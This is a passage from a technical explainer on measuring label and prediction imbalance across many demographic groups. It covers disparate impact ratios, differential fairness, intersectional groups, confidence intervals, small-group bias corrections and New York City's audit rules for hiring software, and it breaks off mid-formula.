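The definition is modeled on differential privacy, a standard that limits how much anyone can learn about individuals from the output of a calculation, and it provides a similar guarantee. If a lender's decisions are ε-differentially fair, learning only that an applicant got a loan can change the odds that the applicant belongs to one group rather than another by at most a factor of e^ε.

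Calculating ε for training data requires only the counts of each label in each group. Subtracting the data's ε from the model's measures how far the model has widened the largest ratio. Foulds and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on the Adult census data, with groups such as Black women from the United States. The labels had an ε of 1.91 and the classifier's predictions had an ε of 2.12, so the largest ratio between any two groups grew from 6.7 to 8.3.

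Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan (2021), in *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons*, generalize the same idea. They take any measure of how a model treats a group, calculate it for every group, and divide the lowest value by the highest. In their example, true positive rates range from 0.5 to 0.944, which gives a ratio of 0.53. For the rate of positive predictions, the ratio is the lowest DI among all pairs, which equals e^−ε for that one label. For models that choose among more than two labels, they calculate the ratio for each label and keep the lowest.

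### Three datasets with the same ratio

Each of these datasets has five groups of equal size:

| Dataset | Label rates | DI of the most imbalanced pair | Groups below four-fifths of the highest rate | Pairs with a DI below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.30 | 0.5 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 0.60, 0.30, 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.5 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 0.60, 0.52, 0.45, 0.38, 0.30 | 0.5 | 3 | 7 |

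In A, one group has a lower rate than the others, and the cause is probably something particular to that group. In B, one group has a higher rate than the others, so a developer should first find out why. In C, the rates form a gradient, as one might expect across age or income groups, and an explanation would have to cover all five groups. The amount of inequality also differs. With 1,000 people in each group, raising every group's rate to 0.60 would take 300 more positive labels in A, 1,200 in B and 750 in C.

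Wang and colleagues make the same point with three groups. The largest difference is 0.7 whether the true positive rates are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8 or 0.1, 0.6 and 0.8, and the more groups there are, the more rates this measure ignores. The hiring model in *Group Fairness Metrics* selects 23% of men, 15% of women and 11% of non-binary applicants, so the lowest DI is 0.48. The ratio between women and men is 0.66, also well below four-fifths, but a reader who saw only the 0.48 would not know that. *Group Fairness Metrics* warns that such summaries don't identify the groups or give their rates.

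R also doesn't depend on the number of people in the lowest group. If the last group in A had 20 members, it would need 6 more positive labels to match the others' rate, a gap that could easily be chance. If it had 20,000 members, it would need 6,000 more, but R would be the same. Foulds and colleagues wanted this property because it protects minorities, but it also means that R can't show how many people a disparity affects. *Utility and limitations of measures of health inequities* raises the same objection to the range, a measure used in health research that compares only the extreme groups, and notes that the range may therefore have little relevance to policy.

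Health researchers have also tested how much the omitted groups matter. *Summary Measures of Health Inequality* distinguishes simple measures, which compare two subgroups, from complex measures, which use all of them and often weight them by size. *Quantifying Inequalities in Childhood Immunization Using Summary Measures of Health Inequality* applied both kinds to vaccination rates. For the third dose of the diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis vaccine, simple and complex measures mostly led to the same conclusions about inequality between income groups and between regions. For "zero-dose" children, who have not had a first dose, the simple and complex measures of regional inequality were only weakly correlated. One outlying subgroup could make a difference or ratio large, and the study suggests that these simple measures may work better when there are few subgroups. The two extreme groups are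 therefore sometimes an adequate summary, but checking this requires looking at the other groups.

### How categories change the ratio

Merging groups can only lower R or leave it the same, and splitting a group can only raise R or leave it the same. The reason is that a merged group's rate is a weighted average. If two groups have n₁ and n₂ examples and rates r₁ and r₂, the merged rate is

(n₁r₁ + n₂r₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

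which lies between r₁ and r₂. After a merger, no group has a rate above the old highest or below the old lowest, so R cannot have risen. It follows that splitting a group cannot lower R, because merging the pieces again would then raise it.

The choice of categories can change the DI greatly. In dataset C, merging the two lowest groups raises the DI from 0.50 to 0.57. Merging the highest group with the lowest, and the second highest with the second lowest, gives three groups that all have a rate of 0.45, which raises the DI to 1. Splitting the groups until each contains one person would make every rate 0 or 1, so the DI would be 0 in any dataset with both labels. A DI is therefore hard to interpret without the list of categories.

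Age has no natural categories, and Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that their method must divide it into bands. Suppose the label rate rises steadily from 0.30 at age 20 to 0.60 at age 60, with equally many people of every age. Two bands of 20 years give a DI of 0.71, four bands of 10 years give 0.60, and eight bands of 5 years give 0.55, so two teams could report different DIs for the same data by choosing different bands. Ghosh and colleagues also note that their method cannot represent people who belong partly to two groups, such as someone with one Black and one white parent.

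Racial categories can be broad. Wang and colleagues discuss "Asian Pacific Islander", which includes Hmong, Japanese, Cambodian and Indian people and dates from a political effort in the late 1960s to unite disparate groups. If some of these groups have high label rates and others have low ones, the merged category's rate will fall in between, and R will not reflect the high or the low rates. The category "Other" has the same problem. Wang and colleagues recommend evaluating models on the most detailed groups available, even though some algorithms learn better from broader ones.

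According to Fairlearn's documentation, finer groups make it more likely that some group will fail a fairness metric. This is partly due to chance, but by the algebra above it holds even when every rate is exact. A long list of labels can also include some that are not really groups. One of OK Aura's 15 accent labels is "unknown", so the most imbalanced pair could be speakers from one region and speakers whose accent nobody recorded.

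### Combined attributes

Combining sex with age produces smaller groups, such as women aged 21 to 30. This is a form of splitting, so R for the combination is at least as high as R for sex or age alone. Foulds and colleagues prove this for any number of attributes and illustrate it with a university's admissions, using figures adapted from a medical study. The table gives the DI for both labels:

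| Groups compared | Lowest and highest admission rates | DI of admissions | DI of refusals | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two genders | 0.780 and 0.826 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.23 |
| Two races | 0.720 and 0.882 | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.87 |
| Four combinations | 0.688 and 0.931 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 1.51 |

Someone who checked admissions one attribute at a time would find no ratio below four-fifths, but the ratio for the combined attributes is below it. The rule about R holds even though these figures contain a Simpson's reversal, in which the university admits gender A more often within each race but gender B more often overall.

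The theorem means that a developer who keeps R low for the most detailed combinations also keeps it low for every single attribute and every partial combination, and doesn't need to check those separately. The reverse is not true. Ghosh and colleagues give an example in which a test passes all the Black men and white women and nobody else. With four groups of equal size, half of each sex and half of each race pass, so the DI is 1 for each attribute and 0 for their combination. Such cases are possible, though the agencies behind the 1978 Guidelines thought them unlikely and may be right about most hiring procedures.

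The difficulty is the number of groups. OK Aura's two sexes, five age bands and 15 accent labels make 150 combinations and 11,175 pairs, with an average of 39 clips per combination. Himmelreich and colleagues count 2,592 combinations for a plausible European audit covering attributes such as ethnicity and nationality, even without age. *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) says that differential fairness covers every group regardless of size but suffers from a lack of data at the finer intersections.

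### Zero rates and excluded groups

With so many small groups, some are likely to have no positive labels. The DI of the most imbalanced pair is then 0, whatever the other rates are, and it stays at 0 until every group has at least one positive label. For example, rates of 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 and 0 give the same DI as rates of 0.60, 0, 0, 0 and 0.

Foulds and colleagues offer a smoothed version of differential fairness for small counts. For a label with two values, it replaces each group's rate with

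(positives + α) / (examples + 2α)

where α is a small number that the analyst chooses. With α = 1, a group with no positives among 5 examples gets a rate of 1/7 = 0.14, while a group with none among 500 gets 0.002. This keeps R finite and treats a zero in a large group as more serious than a zero in a small one.

However, smoothing pulls small groups towards one half, which can mislead when positive labels are rare. Suppose every other group has 20 positives among 1,000 examples. Their smoothed rate is 0.021, so the group with no positives among 5 appears to have the highest rate, and R is 6.8. With α = 0.1, the small group's smoothed rate would be 0.019 and R would be close to 1. The result for a small group can therefore depend more on α than on the data.

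A simpler solution is to leave out small groups, as López and colleagues did throughout and Narla did in one check. Removing a group takes one rate off the list, so it can only lower R or leave it unchanged. Suppose the positive labels in five accent groups are 600 of 1,000, 220 of 400, 27 of 60, 9 of 30 and 1 of 8. The DI depends heavily on the minimum size:

| Minimum group size | Lowest remaining rate | DI |
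|---|---|---|
| None | 0.125 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 0.92 |

A minimum group size is sensible because one positive label among eight people is very little evidence. But anyone who set the minimum after seeing the results could largely choose which DI to report. Publishing the excluded groups' counts alongside the DI would let readers judge that choice.

Differential fairness also leaves out any group with no examples, so a company could improve its figures by no longer recording speakers with a certain accent. Himmelreich and colleagues argue that a fairness measure should never look better merely because someone has dropped a group's data. R fails this requirement whenever the dropped group was the only one with the highest or lowest rate. However, they also argue that ratios can give a developer an incentive to collect more data when the true rates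 are nearly equal, because the estimates will become more accurate and the apparent gap will probably shrink.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) offers an alternative to a cut-off. It compares each group with everyone else and counts only the part of the difference that sampling variation can't explain. If a 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.03 to 0.21, the group contributes 0.03, and if the interval includes zero, it contributes nothing. Small groups stay in the calculation, but a real disparity in a very small group will usually add nothing, much as if the group were excluded.

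### Attributes with different numbers of groups

An attribute with more groups tends to have a lower DI even if the rates vary no more from group to group, so ranking attributes by DI can mislead. López and colleagues rank attributes this way when they describe accent as their most severe imbalance.

If each group's true label rate were a random number between 0.30 and 0.60, the lower and higher rates of two groups would average 0.40 and 0.50, which gives a DI of 0.80. With 15 groups, the lowest and highest rates would average about 0.32 and 0.58, a DI of 0.55. Sex, with two groups, would then be on the four-fifths threshold and accent, with 15, far below it, although the same process generated both sets of rates. Errors from small samples would widen the difference.

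The lower DI for accent still measures a real difference between two accent groups, and it would matter to a developer who wants to protect whichever group is worst off. But it isn't evidence that accent influences the labels more than sex does.

### When the worst pair improves

A developer who tries to raise the DI of the most imbalanced pair has no incentive to reduce the gaps among the other groups. If a company raises the lowest rate in dataset C from 0.30 to 0.38, the DI rises from 0.50 to 0.63, but the six ratios among the other four groups stay the same. Other gaps can also grow. If C's rates changed instead to 0.58, 0.58, 0.32, 0.32 and 0.32, the DI would rise from 0.50 to 0.55, but the third group's rate would drop from 0.45 to 0.32, and its ratio to the second group's rate would drop from 0.87 to 0.55.

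The DI also rises if the highest rate falls, for instance because a developer discards some positive examples from the group with that rate. Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Without Leveling Down*, criticise differential fairness for rewarding this kind of change. In their example, one model has a true positive rate of 0.50 for the worst-off group and 0.60 for the best-off, and a second model has 0.65 and 0.95. The ratios are 0.83 and 0.68, so the first model counts as fairer, although the second is better for both groups.

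They add that levelling down is easy to miss when there are many groups. Most people belong to neither the best-off nor the worst-off group, so overall accuracy barely changes. Maheshwari and colleagues used a measure that also counts how well the worst-off group does to test popular methods for training fairer models, and none consistently beat a simple baseline. Levelling down is less obviously harmful in a dataset, because deleting the record of a loan doesn't take the loan away from anyone, but it leaves the model with fewer positive examples to learn from.

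Wang and colleagues found that the largest difference between groups can be small even when their hierarchy is stable. They trained models on Californian census data to predict income for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In an ordinary model, the largest difference in true positive rates was 13.9 percentage points. Four of five fairness methods reduced it, one to 2.8 points. But with every method, the group with the highest label rate in the data still ranked above the group with the lowest, on average over five runs. Wang and colleagues worry that small disadvantages will compound if every system ranks the same group lower.

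A ranking doesn't show the size of the gaps, and being last by 2.8 points is much better than being last by 13.9. Wang and colleagues accept that the maximum difference is useful and want researchers to report other information with it. In a comparison with more groups, the algorithm with the smallest maximum difference was not the one that most disrupted the existing ranking, so the choice of measure would have changed which algorithm looked fairest.

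One response is to consider the other groups in turn after the worst-off one. In *Lexicographically Fair Learning*, Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021) first minimise the highest error rate of any group. Among the models that achieve this, they choose those with the lowest second-highest error rate, then the lowest third-highest, and so on. Their example shows that a small estimation error can change the result substantially. One model has error rates of 50%, 50% and 0% for three groups, and another has slightly over 50%, 0% and 50%. The procedure picks the first model. But if the developer slightly overestimates the lowest achievable maximum, the procedure can mix the two models, which gives error rates of just over 50%, 25% and 25% and so raises the lowest error rate from 0% to 25%.

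Himmelreich and colleagues question whether equality is the right aim. They suggest asking whether a model meets an absolute standard of "well enough" for every group. Making the model worse for the best-off group can never help it meet that standard. But a standard of 70% accuracy would not distinguish a model that is right about 75% of one group and 99% of another from one that is right about 99% of both. The idea is also harder to apply to training labels. A developer can decide how many clips of the wake-up phrase are enough for each accent, but there is no obvious answer to what share of a group's loan applications a lender should have approved.

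## How chance exaggerates the most imbalanced pair

The DI of the screening firm's labels is exactly 0.74 in this dataset. But people usually want to draw a conclusion about whatever produced the labels, such as the firm's habits, and they expect it to hold for next year's applicants. Each group's label rate would differ a little next year even if the firm changed nothing. This chance variation affects every ratio, and the most unequal of many pairs will tend to be one whose rates chance has pushed further apart.

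### A confidence interval for two groups

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 samples. For a ratio, the usual method works with the logarithm, on which 0.5 and 2 are equally far from equality. If two groups have label rates p₁ and p₂ and n₁ and n₂ examples, the standard error of ln(p₁/p₂), which is the typical size of its chance error, is approximately

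√((1−p₁)/(n₁p₁) + (1−p₂)/(n₂p₂))

Each term is the variance of the logarithm of one group's rate. A rate p estimated from n independent examples has a variance of p(1−p)/n. A small change in p changes ln p by that amount divided by p, so the variance of ln p is p(1−p)/n divided by p², or (1−p)/(np). The standard error is the square root of the sum of the two groups' variances. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the logarithm of the ratio, and exponentiating both ends converts them back to ratios.

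Since np is the number of positive labels in a group, a group with thousands of examples but few positives can still give a very imprecise ratio.

For the screening firm, with 200 applicants in each group, the standard error is 0.055 and the interval is 0.67 to 0.83. The records are strong evidence that the underlying rates differ, but the underlying ratio could still be above or below four-fifths.

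Raghavan and Kim compare two firms that each hire 30% of men and 20% of women, a ratio of 0.67. The first had 100 applicants of each sex and the second had 10:

| | Men hired | Women hired | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First firm | 30 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.67 | 0.41 to 1.09 |
| Second firm | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0.67 | 0.14 to 3.2 |

If the second firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the four-fifths rule would have indicated adverse impact against men. Raghavan and Kim consider the disparity clearly more meaningful at the first firm, and the narrower interval there supports this view. But even the first firm's interval includes 1. A chi-squared test, one of the significance tests that courts use, gives a p-value of about 0.10, so a difference at least this large would arise about one time in ten if the firm had no tendency to favour either sex.

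Few people who report a DI give a confidence interval. *Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning* (2018) objects that researchers often use fairness measures "as a score without statistical control". Besse and colleagues' intervals for the Adult census data were fairly narrow because the dataset has about 48,000 people. In the much smaller German Credit dataset, they found a DI of 0.77 by applicants' origin, with an interval from 0.68 to 0.87. They conclude that the data cannot show discrimination by the bank, because the ratio is not significantly below 0.8. But the interval doesn't show that the ratio is above 0.8 either, and it excludes 1, so the two groups' rates seem to differ.

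Besse and colleagues calculate their intervals on the ratio instead of its logarithm. On the Adult data, they checked this method against the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the data at random, with replacement, and recalculates the ratio for each. The intervals were almost identical (0.349 to 0.384 and 0.349 to 0.385). This method works less well in small samples. It would give Raghavan and Kim's second firm an interval from −0.37 to 1.71, although a ratio of rates cannot be negative. For the first firm it would give 0.34 to 0.995, which just excludes 1, while the interval based on the logarithm includes it.

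### Picking the extremes from many groups

Suppose an attribute has 15 groups with 100 examples each, and the true label rate is 0.5 in all of them. The true DI is 1 for every pair. The DI that an analyst should expect to see for the most imbalanced pair follows from a short calculation:

1. Each group's observed rate varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.05.
2. The distance between the highest and lowest of 15 random draws from a normal distribution averages 3.47 standard deviations. Here that is 3.47 × 0.05 = 0.174.
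3. Half of this distance lies on each side of 0.5, so the lowest rate averages about 0.413 and the highest about 0.587.
4. The ratio is 0.413/0.587 = 0.70.

(Strictly, this is the ratio of the averages and not the average ratio, but the two are close when the spread is small compared with the rates.)

The average distance is 2.33 standard deviations for 5 groups and 1.13 for 2 groups. The next table repeats the calculation for three group sizes. Without chance variation, every number in the table would be 1.

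| Examples in each group | 2 groups | 5 groups | 15 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

With 100 examples per group, five identical groups are enough to bring the expected DI slightly below four-fifths. Rare labels make the problem worse. If the true rate were 0.1 instead of 0.5, 15 groups of 100 would have an expected DI of about 0.3.

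An ordinary confidence interval doesn't help here, because it is valid only if the analyst chose the two groups before seeing the data. For rates of 0.413 and 0.587 with 100 examples in each group, the interval for the ratio is 0.53 to 0.94. This excludes 1, so an analyst would conclude that the two groups differ, even though all 15 groups have the same underlying rate.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% error rate by the number of comparisons. With 105 pairs, the interval has to extend 3.49 standard errors on each side instead of 1.96, which gives 0.42 to 1.17. This interval correctly includes 1, but the estimate is still 0.70. Another option is to find the most imbalanced pair in one half of the data and calculate its DI in the other half. The second half had no influence on the choice, so the selection does not exaggerate its ratio. However, this ratio is based on only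 half as many examples, and the chosen pair may not be the one with the largest true difference.

The same exaggeration occurs when the groups really differ. The group with the lowest observed rate probably has a low true rate, but chance has probably also lowered its observed rate, so its rate in new data would tend to be closer to those of the other groups.

### Removing the noise from a measure of spread

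Other summaries also have this problem. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) tested six ways to summarise how much a model's performance varies between groups. The six are the maximum pairwise ratio, the difference between the highest and lowest values, the largest distance from the average, the mean distance from the average, the variance, and the generalised entropy index, which comes from research on economic inequality.

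Lum and colleagues simulated 5,000 people divided equally into between 5 and 150 groups. The groups' true accuracies were evenly spaced between a lower limit and 0.9. They tried several lower limits, including 0.9 itself, at which the model is equally accurate for every group. They drew each group's observed accuracy at random, as if testing a model on the people in that group, and then compared six measures of variation calculated from the observed accuracies with the same measures calculated from the true ones. Averaged over 1,000 runs, all six measures overstated the true variation.

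The overstatement grew with the number of groups, partly because the groups shrank from 1,000 people each when there were five to 33 each when there were 150. Lum and colleagues note that the pattern may not hold when groups differ in size, since an attribute with a few very small groups can also produce a large error. They give the example of a model that reads text by authors in 15 age groups and 40 language groups. If the true variation were the same for both attributes, these measures would tend to make the model look less fair across language groups than across age groups.

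The variance has an advantage over the other five measures, because there is an exact formula for the overstatement:

expected observed variance = true variance + average sampling variance

The sampling variance of a group's rate is p(1−p)/n, so an analyst can estimate it for each group and subtract the average from the observed variance. If the result is negative, Lum and colleagues set it to zero. For the 15 identical groups above, the observed variance and the sampling variance both average 0.05² = 0.0025, so the difference is 0. The statistician William Cochran introduced this correction in 1954.

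Bootstrapping an interval for the corrected variance involves resampling people within each group and recalculating the corrected variance each time. This adds a second round of chance variation to the one already in the observed rates. Suppose there are 100 groups of 50 people, with a true accuracy of 0.8 in every group. Chance alone produces a variance of 0.8 × 0.2/50 = 0.0032 in the observed accuracies, and the resampled accuracies have a variance of about 0.0063. Subtracting only one round of chance variation leaves about 0.003, although the true variance is 0. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract both rounds, which they call the double-corrected estimator.

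They tested it with 100 groups and 5,000 people. In some simulations every group had 50 people, and in others the sizes ranged from 10 to 90. The true accuracy was either 0.8 everywhere or evenly spaced from 0.1 to 0.9. The table gives the share of 95% bootstrap intervals, out of 1,000, that contained the true variance:

| Group sizes | True accuracy | No correction | One correction | Double correction |
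|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal | Equal | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Equal | Unequal | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal | Unequal | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

The zeros in the column without correction were almost inevitable, because the true variance is 0 when the groups are equally accurate, and a variance calculated from noisy rates is almost always above 0. The last two rows are more worrying, because the groups there do differ and the uncorrected intervals still miss the true value at least five times out of six.

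Lum and colleagues then applied the method to a model that predicts high incomes in the Adult data. The test set had five racial groups and eight age groups. American Indian and Eskimo people made up 0.9% of the test data, and people aged over 85 made up 0.1%, or about 15 people. Without correction, the intervals for the variance of the true positive rate excluded zero for both race and age, which suggests a definite disparity. With the double correction, both included zero. True positive rates are especially vulnerable to chance because they are calculated only from people who actually have high incomes, about a quarter of the dataset, which makes the groups even smaller.

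The model may still treat racial and age groups unequally, but the test set has too few people in some groups to establish that it does.

The study concerns model performance, but its argument applies unchanged to label rates, because the simulation treats accuracy as successes divided by trials, and a label rate is likewise positive labels divided by examples. The correction loses some information because a variance doesn't show which group is lowest or how far it is below the others. The variance can therefore replace the DI as a measure of how much an attribute matters, but not as a way of finding the group that needs attention.

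### Many clips from one speaker

All these formulas assume that examples are independent, which means roughly that once you know the group's rate, one applicant's label doesn't help predict another's. This is reasonable for job applicants, but a speech dataset may contain dozens of clips from the same person.

Suppose Raghavan and Kim's rates of 20% and 30% were the shares of clips containing a wake-up phrase in two accents, with 100 clips for each accent. If every clip came from a different speaker, the interval for the ratio would be 0.41 to 1.09, as for the first firm. If each accent instead had 10 speakers with 10 clips each, and each speaker said the phrase in all of their clips or in none, a speaker's other nine clips would add no information to the first. Each accent would in effect have 10 examples, and the interval would be 0.14 to 3.2, as for the second firm.

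Most datasets fall somewhere in between. The standard adjustment multiplies the variance by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of clips per speaker and ρ is the correlation between the labels of two clips from one speaker. With 10 clips per speaker and a correlation of 0.3, the variance is 3.7 times as large. The 100 clips are worth about 27 independent ones, and the interval is 0.26 to 1.72. The bias of the extremes also grows. For 15 identical groups of 100 clips with a true rate of 0.5, the expected DI falls from 0.70 to 0.50.

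The correlation depends on how the company organised the recordings. It will be high if some speakers attended a session that recorded only the phrase and others attended one that recorded mostly other sentences, as could have happened in OK Aura's two rounds. If every speaker read the same list, each would have the same label rate by design, and the ordinary formula would overstate the uncertainty in the label rates. A detector's errors, unlike the labels, would still cluster by speaker, because a detector that misses a speaker's voice once will probably miss it again.

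The usual remedy is to bootstrap whole speakers instead of single clips. This requires a reasonable number of speakers, but OK Aura's test set has only four non-native speakers. That is too few to provide good evidence about non-native speakers in general, whatever adjustment is used.

### The cost of leaving out small groups

Small groups produce the most extreme rates, so the common remedy is to drop them. In *Towards Reliable Assessments of Demographic Disparities in Multi-Label Image Classifiers*, Hall, Chern and colleagues (2023) examined how well models recognise household objects in photographs from different continents. For each type of object, they took the largest gap in performance between any two continents. Many of the largest gaps were for objects with fewer than 30 photographs per continent. Musical instruments, for example, had one photograph from Africa and seven from Europe,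 and dishwashers had two from Africa and four from Asia. They therefore required at least 30 photographs per continent, and they describe the choice of minimum as a trade-off between narrower intervals and covering more of the data.

Setting a minimum group size can change the result while removing very little data. In Narla's test on the COMPAS recidivism dataset, leaving out racial groups with fewer than 30 records removes only 8 of 1,235 records but changes the conclusions.

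Those eight people are also left out of the audit. Lum and colleagues warn that dropping small groups may further marginalise people who are already marginalised, and groups are dropped far more often when attributes are combined. In the Adult data, some combinations of race and gender have fewer than 50 people, and many combinations of race and ten-year age band have only one. A minimum group size of 30 would exclude all of these single-person groups from the report.

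A minimum group size does not remove the bias either. Fifteen identical groups with exactly 30 examples each would all pass a 30-example minimum, yet with a true rate of 0.5 their expected DI is 0.52 rather than 1. The minimum removes the most extreme ratios, but the analyst still compares the highest and lowest rates among the remaining groups.

### How many examples a gap requires

Ivrissimtzis and colleagues turn the question of sample size into a measure of bias. For two error rates, they calculate how many people a test would need in each group to detect the difference reliably. The more people it needs, the less biased the algorithm. Their formula is

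N = ½ × ((z_α + z_β) / (arcsin √ε₁ − arcsin √ε₂))²

where ε₁ and ε₂ are the error rates, and z_α and z_β are constants set by the chosen significance level and the chance of detecting a real difference. Changing these constants multiplies every N by the same factor, so it never changes the ranking of two algorithms. With their settings, which include a 90% chance of detection, the results for some pairs of error rates are:

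| Error rates | Difference | Ratio | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 30% | 0.10 | 1.5 | 319 |
| 10% and 20% | 0.10 | 2 | 213 |
| 0% and 10% | 0.10 | undefined | 42 |
| 20% and 40% | 0.20 | 2 | 88 |
| 5% and 10% | 0.05 | 2 | 463 |

The measure indicates more bias where errors are rarer among rows with the same difference, but less among rows with the same ratio. It also remains sensible when both error rates approach zero, because N then grows without limit, whereas the ratio can take any value. For the Asian faces described earlier, the fifth face recognition algorithm is the fairest by both the success rates and N (214 people, against 154 for the first).

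The measure comes from significance testing but does not correct for chance. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues state that they take the observed rates as given. Both of Raghavan and Kim's firms would score 319, although one has ten times as many applicants. A small group with an extreme rate would seem to need very few people, so it would look like a case of severe bias.

The formula is more useful for planning. A good chance of detecting a DI of 0.8 requires about 420 examples per group when the label rates are 40% and 50%, but about 19,000 when they are 1.6% and 2%. Few datasets have that many examples for every accent.

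### Tests that adapt to the size of the group

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) keeps small groups in the analysis but requires stronger evidence for them. It compares each group's rate of positive predictions with that of everyone else. If the group and the rest each have at least 30 positive and 30 negative predictions, it uses a standard test based on the normal distribution. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian method, which starts by treating all rates as equally plausible, updates on the counts, and takes the middle 95% of the resulting values for the difference as the interval. A group fails only if its interval excludes zero.

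They also work out when a group is too small to test. If half of all predictions are negative, a group of 10 people needs at least 9 negatives before the test finds a disadvantage. If 90% are negative, a group needs at least 35 people, all of them negative. When each person has a 10% chance of a positive prediction, all 35 will be negative about 2.5% of the time (0.9³⁵ ≈ 0.025), and a smaller group would be all negative more often. The same limit applies to labels. In a dataset where a tenth of the labels are positive, a group of 20 with no positives has a DI of 0, the worst possible value, but the test cannot show that a group this small is worse off.

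A pass/fail test for each group doesn't show how large the disparities are. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* uses the same intervals to calculate the "significant excess" described earlier, which counts only the part of a gap beyond chance. The method also uses the logarithm of the DI. For the screening firm, the end of the interval closest to equality is a ratio of 0.83, so the excess is −ln 0.83 = 0.19. The excess is zero for both of Raghavan and Kim's firms.

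The paper then uses this idea in training. Most methods for training fairer models penalise every observed gap between groups, so a model can lose accuracy by correcting gaps that are only noise. The new method, SAFER, mainly penalises the part of a gap that exceeds what chance could explain. The researchers compared it with six other methods on five datasets, looking for the most accurate predictions among models that reduced the average excess in true positive rates by at least half. They measured accuracy by log loss, which is lower for better predictions:

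| Dataset | Groups | SAFER | Same model, penalising every gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 228 | 0.383 | 0.411 |
| COMPAS | 35 | 0.625 | 0.634 |
| German Credit | 32 | 0.535 | 0.536 |
| Taiwan credit | 285 | 0.448 | 0.453 |
| Public health coverage | 71 | 0.520 | 0.522 |

The advantage is clearest on Adult, where the training groups averaged about 20 people, only 5 of them with high incomes. On German Credit, the two methods are practically tied. But almost none of the gaps there are statistically significant, and a version of SAFER without the significance threshold did much worse as the penalty increased. Its log loss rose from about 0.53 to 0.69, the same as giving everyone a probability of one half, so it lost nearly all its predictive ability in removing differences that may not have existed.

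The comparison somewhat favours SAFER, because the researchers judged fairness by the same kind of excess that SAFER is designed to reduce. They also calculated the average excess from ordinary 95% intervals, without adjusting for the number of groups. If all 228 groups in Adult had equal true rates, about 11 would still show an excess by chance. The researchers do adjust for multiple comparisons when they count the groups with significant disparities, and they suggest adding a similar adjustment to the training method.

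A real disparity in a small group can have an excess of zero. SAFER does little about this harder problem, and an audit that reports only the excess would leave out the disparity. If clips from a group of eight speakers almost never contain the wake-up phrase, the cause might be chance or a serious fault in the recording plan. Recording more speakers from that group would show which.

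## Other ways to report imbalance across several groups

The DI of the most imbalanced pair leaves out every group between the two extremes. To include them, a developer can publish a ratio for each group or combine all the rates into one number. Either way, the developer must decide what to compare each group with. A combined number also depends on whether large groups count for more than small ones.

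### What to compare each group with

For an attribute with K groups, Žliobaitė lists three options: comparing every pair of groups, comparing each group with everyone outside it (K comparisons), or comparing each group with one chosen reference group (K−1 comparisons). Žliobaitė also describes a ratio that divides a group's rate by the overall rate. The 1978 Guidelines use the highest group rate as the denominator, so the reference group is whichever group has the highest rate in the data.

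The choice can change the conclusion about a group. Take the earlier datasets A (four groups at 0.60 and one at 0.30), B (one at 0.60 and four at 0.30) and C (0.60, 0.52, 0.45, 0.38 and 0.30), with five equal groups in each. The table shows the ratio for a group with a rate of 0.30:

| Compared with | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The highest group | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Everyone else | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
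| The overall rate | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.67 |

In B, the low groups make up most of "everyone else" for one another, so each of them looks nearly normal. A developer who applied a four-fifths threshold to the second or third row would find no group below it in B, although four of the five groups have half the rate of the fifth. Comparing a group with the overall rate understates the imbalance especially when the group is large, because the overall rate includes the group itself. If a group makes up 90% of the data and has a rate of 0.30, while everyone else has a rate of 0.60, its ratio to the overall rate is 0.91.

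Dividing by the highest rate avoids this problem but makes every ratio depend on one group. If that group is small, its rate may be high by chance, which lowers all the other ratios. The highest rate can also change over time. If it rises in C from 0.60 to 0.75 next year and nothing else changes, the other four ratios all fall by a fifth, and a reader who sees only the ratios might think those four groups' rates had fallen. A fixed reference group makes comparisons over time easier, if that group is large enough to have a stable rate.

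New York City requires a ratio for every category when employers use hiring software. Local Law 144 of 2021 bars an employer from using an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. Under the city's 2023 rules, the auditor calculates each category's impact ratio by dividing its selection rate by that of the most selected category. If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each category that scores above the median of the whole sample in place of the selection rate.

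The auditor must do this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, which the 1978 Guidelines did not require. The auditor may leave out a category with less than 2% of the data, but the summary must then justify the exclusion and give the category's number of applicants and its rate. The summary must also state how many people the audit left out because their category was unknown. Although the law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require confidence intervals, its format would let a reader tell A, B and C apart immediately.

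### Combining the gaps into one number

One still has to decide how to combine the comparisons. Žliobaitė recommends reporting the maximum, based on conversations with legal experts, and mentions a sum weighted by group size as an alternative. Most other measures are averages of some kind. In the formulas below, r is a group's label rate, p is its share of the examples, μ is the overall label rate and h is the highest group rate.

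The average shortfall from the highest group is

Σ(h − r) / ((K − 1) × h)

In A, one group out of four falls short by half, so the average is 12.5%. A similar measure takes distances from the overall rate in both directions:

Σ|r − μ| / (K × μ)

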